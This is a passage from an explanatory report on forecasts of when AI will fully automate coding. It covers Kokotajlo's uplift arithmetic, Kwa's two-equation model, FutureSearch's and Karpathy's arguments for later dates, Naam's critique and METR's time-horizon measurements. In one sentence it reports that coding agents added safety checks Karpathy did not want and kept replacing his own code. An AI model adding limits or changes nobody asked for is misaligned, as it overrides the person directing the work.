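Kokotajlo's medians are 2x today and 20x at AC, so the gain (the multiplier minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

Each of the three numbers is partly a guess. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study published in February 2026 found a range of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this range was too low, since developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the other end, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI was speeding up all AI research labor 1.7x, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

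The five-month doubling time is longer than the 3.5 months that the staff surveys suggest, partly because Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Uplift at AC is 32x in the median case of the full model, but the forecasters used a lower figure because the model does not account for AI that can replace human coders while doing some of their tasks less efficiently.

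The table shows what happens to the date when one of these numbers changes.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.25 | Early 2030 |
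| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

Even a large disagreement about today's uplift changes the date fairly little. If one person thinks AI doubles engineers' speed and another thinks it adds only 4%, but they agree on the doubling time, their dates are less than two years apart. Doubling the doubling time delays the date by almost as much. The uplift level at AC matters least, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months.

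The row for 1.04x is also a little too pessimistic as an interpretation of METR's study, which appeared in February. By the same formula, the gain would have more than doubled by August. If 1.04x was right in February, AC arrives in late 2029.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post raised a more basic objection. Uplift measures how much AI helps human coders, but AC has to work without them. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people had to do the remaining 5%, they would work 20 times as fast, but the company could not finish anything without them. A 20x uplift is therefore not enough to establish AC. The forecast also assumes that an AI this useful could do the remaining tasks somehow, even if badly.

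The full model makes that assumption explicit. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of ability. The forecasters enter today's uplift and its doubling time, and the simulation calculates how much effective compute AC needs. Uplift doubles faster as AC approaches, because few tasks remain and AI is speeding up research. The simple formula keeps the doubling time constant, so it tends to give later dates than the full model from the same starting point.

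### The revenue method

One advantage of using revenue is that companies report it. In December 2025 the project tried a very crude version of this method. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

The August 2026 version predicts revenue from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of from the date. The leading company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess the annual revenue of a leading company that has just built an AC, find the ECI score that corresponds to it, and use the simulation to estimate when AI will reach that score. A slowdown in data-center construction or a speedup from automated research therefore changes the revenue forecast too.

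The index was rising by 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold growth in annual revenue. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon, and their medians for the current rate were between fivefold and sevenfold. A hundredfold increase takes two years at tenfold growth a year, but almost three at fivefold.

It's hard to say how much a company with an AC would earn, and revenue can rise without better AI, for example if a company raises its prices or moves chips from research to serving customers. Lifland and colleagues gave the most weight to uplift, because they had a clearer idea of its value at AC and expected its growth to be closer to exponential.

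With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look, because each one only estimates how much effective compute AC needs, and the same simulation then turns that amount into a date. If the simulation gets the growth of effective compute wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The forecasters also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing the uplift inputs.

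Kokotajlo moved the model's median one month earlier, to November 2027, because AI progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland again allowed for unknown mistakes and scarce data, and settled on January 2030. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Halstead worried, among other things, that AI's judgment and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Weak judgment and trustworthiness had already limited uplift, so the trend partly reflected them, but they might limit it more as other obstacles disappeared.

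Lifland's allowance for mistakes had a good record up to that point, since most of the known errors had made forecasts too early. In August the group fixed another error that would have made the date for AC too early, an approximation that treated current progress as if AI contributed nothing to it. The surprise of November 2026 was in the opposite direction.

### A simpler model

Thomas Kwa's model at METR, published in February 2026, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa found the larger model hard to understand and thought its results depended too heavily on a few assumptions. One of its parameters, which controls whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa therefore left time horizons out and started from estimates of the share of AI research and development that AI already does.

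The model has two equations. The first describes how fast software efficiency, *S*, improves:

rate of increase of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*L* is human labor, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so they get through those tasks twice as fast if AI does half of the research tasks, ten times as fast if it does 90%, and a hundred times as fast if it does 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder.

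The second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

Effective compute is *C* × *S*, and *E* is the amount of it at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter *v* sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. As *f* rises, people get more done, so *S* grows faster, which raises *f* further.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. With *v* in the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Further 17-fold increases raise it to 88%, 95%, 98% and just over 99%. Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year and each 17-fold increase would take about 13 months. Kwa put automation at 25% to 50% in January 2026. Starting from the middle of that range,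 automation would reach 99% after about five of these increases, in autumn 2031. The median in Kwa's simulations is 2032, probably because Kwa also assumes slower growth in chips and staff after 2029.

By the same arithmetic, AI would do 95% of the work almost two years before it did 99%. Automating 95% of the work means a 20x speedup, the level Kokotajlo used for AC. Kwa's date of 2032 for 99% therefore fits well with AC in about 2030, or somewhat sooner if AI automates coding before the rest of research.

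Kwa conservatively assumed that AI never automates the last fraction of the work, that ability never grows superexponentially, and that faster work on one task can't make up for slow work on another. One simplification makes the date earlier, because it lets labor and computing power substitute for each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model. It implies that unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress with the same staff. Lifland found that implausible, but Kwa thought it made little difference over the period in question.

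Two of the parameters matter far more than the others: how quickly improvements become harder, and how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Setting the first close to the pessimistic end of its range still gives 99% automation in 2034. Kwa concluded that 99% automation would come after 2036 only if both were unfavorable. The balance between labor and computing power has little effect, because both grow quickly. But the parameter values are educated guesses drawn from other models and from people Kwa asked. They can't be tested against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

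Broadly similar dates come from older forecasting models that use the human brain to estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040, but by the time the AI Futures Project reviewed it in December 2025, more recent data on chips and algorithms had moved its date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model gave 2034. These dates are for AI that can do almost any work, so coding would probably be automated earlier.

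### Forecasts since METR's report

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast from this range to 2027, although its extrapolation from staff surveys still put SAR in mid-2028. Mowshowitz's forecast from the same month also points to 2028.

The evidence behind the shift is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. A forecaster who had expected AC in 2030 could reasonably respond to the report by moving the date to around 2029 rather than 2027.

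Greenblatt's early 2026 forecast for Redwood Research uses a milestone close to SAR. A company reaches this milestone when losing everyone who works on AI research and development would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's median was early 2031, with about a 30% chance by the end of 2028. Ajeya Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. Both forecasts were made before METR's report and may be out of date.

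Greenblatt had already moved to earlier dates because of AI's success on easily verified programming tasks, but little AI research consists of such tasks. Researchers often need expensive experiments to test an idea, or good judgment to interpret the results. Greenblatt thought AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its general ability to do tasks. Greenblatt also expected growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits. If so, AI that narrowly misses the milestone in 2028 could take several more years to reach it.

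OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Information, Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, gave this date on a livestream in autumn 2025 and said the company was aiming for an AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has met the intern goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

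OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal with no stated probability, so it isn't comparable to a forecaster's median. The milestone is also loosely defined. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, while OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision. Such a system would need more research judgment than AC, but OpenAI might still need its human researchers, in which case the system would be weaker than SAR.

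OpenAI's agents still needed human help in the summer of 2026. The company's data show that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The goal also depends on safety decisions. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and that summer it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

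## The case for the mid-2030s

Forecasters with later dates may expect the same progress on programming tests as those with earlier dates. FutureSearch, which worked on the April 2025 forecast with Lifland and Jurkovic, roughly agreed with them about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of short research-engineering tasks. But its median for a superhuman coder (SC) was November 2033, because its forecasters thought AI would need much longer to learn the parts of the job that RE-Bench doesn't test.

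### Where FutureSearch expected delays

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch wrote that the biggest disagreement was over feedback. FutureSearch allowed about 14 months more than the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates for AI to learn to work from a vague description without ready-made tests. Coding agents learn from feedback on whether their attempts succeeded, which is hard to get for a project that lasts months. Schwarz's rough intuition was that if people need six months to produce a training example or check an AI's attempt, a company can hardly build an AI for that task in much less time.

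Many design decisions have flaws that tests don't catch. A database layout can pass every test on the day an engineer writes it and cause trouble only a year later, when another team has to extend it. An agent that learns from test results gets no signal about that later trouble.

The delay may be shorter than Schwarz's intuition suggests, because a company can run hundreds of long projects at once and train on the history of old ones, which records the designs that people later had to replace. The evidence since then is mixed. AI now completes very long tasks when checking is easy, which suggests that feedback matters a great deal. But Redwood Research also found that AI's shortfall on typical internal tasks at AI companies doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

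FutureSearch allowed eight months more than the other forecasters for AI to learn to make large changes to large projects. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the size of the changes AI can make, like the length of the tasks it can do, doubles at a steady rate. FutureSearch thought very large changes were different in kind from small ones, so AI's success on small ones was weak evidence that it would succeed on large ones. Companies might need new training methods and artificial examples of good 20,000-line changes, which FutureSearch expected would take a long time to get working.

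Cost and speed added another seven months. The other forecasters started from Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, was falling about 50-fold a year. FutureSearch expected it to fall tenfold a year. Making an SC a thousand times cheaper would take three years at FutureSearch's rate and less than two at Epoch AI's.

FutureSearch also added ten months for unforeseen problems, and thought the most likely one was communication between agents. Although an SC doesn't have to choose the direction of research, a team of agents told to make one piece of code run faster must still decide which approach to try first, who does what, and how to combine the results.

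These estimates gave a median of January 2032. FutureSearch's forecast is 22 months later, in 2033, because it also accounts for events outside the model, including government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the chance that AI companies would stumble or make superhuman coders a low priority. The joint forecast was supposed to assume that nobody slowed development, so the 2033 date isn't quite comparable with the others. January 2032 is the better figure to compare with forecasts that assume development goes as fast as technically feasible.

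FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) explains some of these adjustments. Experiments can take weeks or months, even when the code is ready quickly. Slower progress also gives governments more time to step in, so one delay can lead to another. And the *AI 2027* scenario requires at least one company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, whereas OpenAI had been talking more about consumer revenue.

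FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) found some support for this last point. OpenAI had moved further toward consumer products, such as its Sora video app, and only Anthropic seemed to be focusing heavily on speeding up its own research. FutureSearch thought Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons. It saw all this, and the later dates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic had adopted during 2025, as light evidence for its original view.

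The argument about priorities is now much weaker. OpenAI's Noam Brown said in September 2026 that the company's top priority, by a wide margin, was building AI that can do AI research, ahead of models that sell, according to a post quoted in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

### What Karpathy thought agents lacked

FutureSearch considered Andrej Karpathy's argument for later dates stronger than its own, at least for AI experts. Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected a "decade of agents" and not a year of them. Karpathy answered that agents couldn't yet do the work of an employee or an intern because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly, and didn't remember what they were told.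 His estimate that these problems would take ten years to solve was an intuition based on about 15 years of watching predictions about AI succeed or fail.

He had also just tried agents on a real project. In a little over a month he had written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT-like system. Agents helped with routine code. They also helped him rewrite one component in Rust, which he didn't know well, because he could check the result against a working Python version and tests. He found them "not net useful" for the core of the project. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight chips during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard tool. They also added safety checks he didn't want and used outdated functions.

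Karpathy concluded that the models were poor at code nobody had written before, which is the kind AI researchers need. He agreed with Patel that this was one reason he expected slower progress than *AI 2027* predicts.

His experience also illustrates the problem of unwritten knowledge. The models missed assumptions in nanochat that were obvious to its author, even though it was a small project by one person. At a large company, an engineer may know that a strange-looking delay in the code prevents a crash on one type of machine, or that another team plans to drop a feature next month. FutureSearch likewise argued that programmers need a vast amount of context about their organization and coworkers to decide how complex a design should be. Companies can give agents more of their messages and records, but that doesn't help with things nobody has written down.

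Karpathy's other argument was about reliability. At Tesla he had learned to think of progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He thought the team had got through two or three nines in roughly five years there. A truck had driven itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and Karpathy had a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, yet in 2025 he still considered self-driving far from finished.

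High reliability matters more as projects get longer. Suppose a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such projects. It finishes 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and 99% at 99.99%.

Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to solve basic perception, whereas language models already have a broad understanding of the world. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that understanding the models had without further engineering. He also thought mistakes in important software could be worse than a car crash, for instance if they leaked the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

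There are other reasons to doubt the comparison with cars. Most coding mistakes aren't fatal, because an agent can run the program, see the error and try again. Even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it may not take the same amount of time, since companies have more computing power and better AI every year. Agents that make mistakes could also meet the definition of an Automated Coder (AC), as long as a company would rather have them than its human engineers.

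Karpathy changed his mind about the agents within months. He thought they had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In February 2026 he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). By March, he said, he hadn't written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026). In May he joined Anthropic, where he planned to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to a Chinese news report, *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* (杨, 2026).

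Karpathy still saw work for people. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* quotes him as saying that agents need "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas". In a 2026 interview quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he felt that he was becoming a bottleneck because he had to know what to build and why.

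Karpathy predicted that it would take a decade to build an agent that could stand in for an employee, so the progress of December 2025 doesn't refute him. But it removed much of his evidence, and most of what he still considers human work is deciding what to build, which is closer to the difference between an AC and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) than to coding. Someone who shares his 2026 view could expect full coding automation well before the mid-2030s.

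### Naam's case against rapid self-improvement

Some forecasters expect early dates partly because they think AI will speed up its own development. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in September 2026 that this feedback loop is far too weak for an intelligence explosion. Naam estimates that it would need to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that better AI makes research 10% more productive. If the loop is just strong enough to sustain itself, the resulting improvement in AI adds another 10%, and so does every later round. If the loop is a fifth as strong, the next round adds 2%, the one after adds 0.4%, and the total gain never exceeds 12.5%. If it is a tenth as strong, the total stays at about 11%.

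Naam's main reason is that ideas become harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. AI could then do more and more of the research without progress visibly speeding up. With Lifland's median settings of December 2025, the feedback loop in the AI Futures Model was also too weak to sustain itself, though much closer to the threshold than in Naam's estimate.

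Even if Naam is right about the loop, coding automation could come soon, because AI would keep improving as companies add chips and researchers. One of the November 2026 extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI doesn't accelerate progress any further, and it still predicts a SAR by the end of 2027. To support a forecast of the mid-2030s, Naam would also have to show that the current pace is slower than it looks or won't last.

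Naam (2026) makes part of the case for the mid-2030s in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI completes shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published any of comparable detail. He also calls it irresponsible that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on the company's progress.

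The strongest evidence for 2027 comes from Anthropic, so Naam could be right about OpenAI and Google while the early forecasts are right about Anthropic. Naam acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. This objection matters a great deal here, because AC and SC count as reached once one leading company has them.

Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and he admits that he could still be underestimating it, as earlier forecasters did.

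### Why early forecasts have a long tail

Even forecasters whose median dates are early see a substantial chance that full coding automation comes after 2035. One reason is that they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, because AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending forever and the supply of chips and good researchers is limited.

A slowdown in compute growth has little effect on near milestones but can delay distant ones by years. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2029 and threefold a year after that. A forecaster who thinks AC needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as at the end of 2026 expects it at the end of 2029. A forecaster who thinks it needs 100,000 times as much expects it in early 2034, instead of at the end of 2031 if growth had stayed tenfold.

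According to the AI Futures Project, a year of new data should on average make its forecasts more certain, but might make them less certain if progress is slower than expected. The remaining probability would then lie in later years, when slower growth in computing power and staff would spread it over a longer period.

Unknown obstacles are another reason to forecast the mid-2030s. In August 2026, Halstead cut the model's chance of AC by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, even though it expected more spending on AI than it had in December 2025, when it last updated the model's data on computing power and staff.

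In Halstead's forecast, the likely remaining wait for AC also grows the longer it fails to arrive. He gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 90% chance by January 2050. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, there is an even chance that it arrives within the next five years. If it hasn't arrived by 2035 either, there is an even chance that it takes more than another 15 years. This makes sense, because each year without AC is evidence that some obstacle is harder than expected.

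### Surveys and track records

It would help to know what larger groups of experts think, but the surveys with the most relevant questions ask about benchmarks, not about when AI could automate coding so fully that a company could manage without human engineers. The LEAP forecasting panel has asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) to predict METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, and AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

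In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

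| What people had to predict | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours, according to most forecasters | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23%, by Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32%, by Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
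| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion, by superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054, the median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd thinks many of his forecasts were too low because he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. It wasn't clear then whether the faster trend would last, but it did. FutureSearch's forecasters may have made a similar mistake. One of them was a superforecaster and another a top forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus, so Todd's results are a reason to move their date earlier.

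These mistakes don't justify moving the date all the way to 2027. If most forecasters misjudged the same trend, their mistakes on several benchmarks count as little more than one mistake. Most of the table also covers things that are easy to measure, while FutureSearch's late date came from the parts of the job that are hard to measure. Forecasters did better on wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

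Several people with later dates have since moved them. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) reported that Schwarz had moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031. Schwarz still thought the obstacles were real but doubted that they would slow development as much as FutureSearch had expected. The reasons included Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon and the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview model, both of which resembled events in *AI 2027*. The conflict is weak evidence of whether AI can manage a large codebase, and hacking tests only some of the skills involved, so a one-year shift seems reasonable.

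Lifland's forecast moved much further. At the end of 2025, his median for AC was 2032. In November 2026, he agreed with Halstead and the rest of their group that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still has a much later median date for full automation, 2040. He gave it in a debate with Kokotajlo published three weeks after METR's report on Anthropic (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Full automation covers far more than programming, so Erdil could expect full coding automation much sooner. He also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, and the two agreed that the difference wasn't huge.

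## What the trend in task length can predict

Most of the forecasts above use METR's time horizons to set a date or to check one. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the trend has flaws but considered it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. There is little doubt that AI completes much longer software tasks every year, but turning that into a date for full automation takes several more assumptions, one of which can move the date by two decades.

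### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable times for a task, for instance because too few people succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with estimated lengths at 29%.

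The AI gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the success rate is 50% and 80%.

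Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. On a curve through those two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model would succeed half the time on 12-hour tasks, 60% of the time on six-hour tasks and about 70% of the time on three-hour tasks. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

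The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work on its own. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. Even among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, an AI's chance of success can vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

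METR also requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they've already tried.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

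METR introduced the method in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), added OpenAI's o3, which had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes.

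In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The figures in the table come from those measurements or later ones of models METR added, and the intervals are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
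| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the length of tasks that AI models can complete has doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

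Part of this speed came from the change of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper for the same models. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The AI Futures Project gave the faster trend in the new version as one of its reasons for shortening its doubling times in April.

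METR added tasks to the collection in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer, others are more open-ended, and the horizon is still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier results, since at that rate the 12-hour horizon of February would have reached about 40 hours by August.

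### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

METR needs plenty of tasks above and below the length at which a model succeeds half the time to estimate that length. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were too hard for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's collection with estimated lengths over eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, so only five were clearly too hard for it.

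METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and fitting a new curve to each sample. If a model fails only a few long tasks, some samples will leave out most of those tasks, making the model's horizon appear far longer. This is why the upper end of the interval is more than five times the estimate for Opus 4.6, but was less than twice the estimate for o3.

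Adding more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. Between the original collection and the January version, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks, and the other lengths were estimates. METR typically times four people per task, so measuring a single 100-hour task takes ten weeks of full-time work in total.

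When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had used Anthropic's internal capability index to predict a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and six hours at 80%. METR's interval is too wide to confirm or rule out the 40-hour prediction. The six-hour prediction was probably too high, since the record 80% horizon in April was about three hours.

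Wide intervals also make it hard to see whether growth has recently changed. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was obviously better. The trend is clear over several years of data, but a few months of data provide very little evidence about it.

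Task lengths are also uncertain. METR's method treats each length as exact, even if it comes from two or three people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (late November 2026) redid the analysis without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If the recorded lengths were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

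One possible exception, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the long tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR reports, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to be.

### From a time horizon to a date

If growth is exponential, a forecaster needs only a formula to turn a horizon into a date:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

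The predicted date depends on three choices: the success rate used to measure the current horizon, the required horizon and the doubling time. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Success rate | Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One year | 4 months | 7.4 | Summer 2028 |
| 80% | One year | 3.6 months | 10.7 | Spring 2029 |
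| 80% | One year | 4 months | 10.7 | September 2029 |
| 80% | Three years | 4 months | 12.3 | March 2030 |
| 80% | One year | 5.5 months | 10.7 | January 2031 |
| 80% | Three years | 5.5 months | 12.3 | October 2031 |

In December 2025, Kokotajlo assumed that an Automated Coder (AC) would require a task length of three years and that task length would double every 5.5 months. In April 2026, he changed these assumptions to one year and four months, respectively. With this formula, the change moves the date from October 2031 to September 2029. His actual medians were earlier, late 2029 and then mid-2028, because the AI Futures Project's simulation also allows growth to accelerate. The gap of more than a year between September 2029 and mid-2028 therefore depends on acceleration that METR's trend line doesn't include.

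Of the three choices, the doubling time usually matters most. Each month added to the doubling time delays the one-year horizon by almost 11 months, whereas tripling the required horizon adds only about six months if the doubling time is four months. If the estimate of the current horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the largest error ErnestScribbler considered, the date shifts by about five months. Even the very wide interval for Opus 4.6 covers only about 15 months of growth.

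The doubling time also depends on which years the forecaster looks at. AI would reach a one-year horizon at 80% in September 2028 with METR's doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but not until November 2031 with its 196 days for the period since 2019. We can't determine statistically which period is the better guide, because that depends on why growth sped up in 2024 and whether the cause will last.

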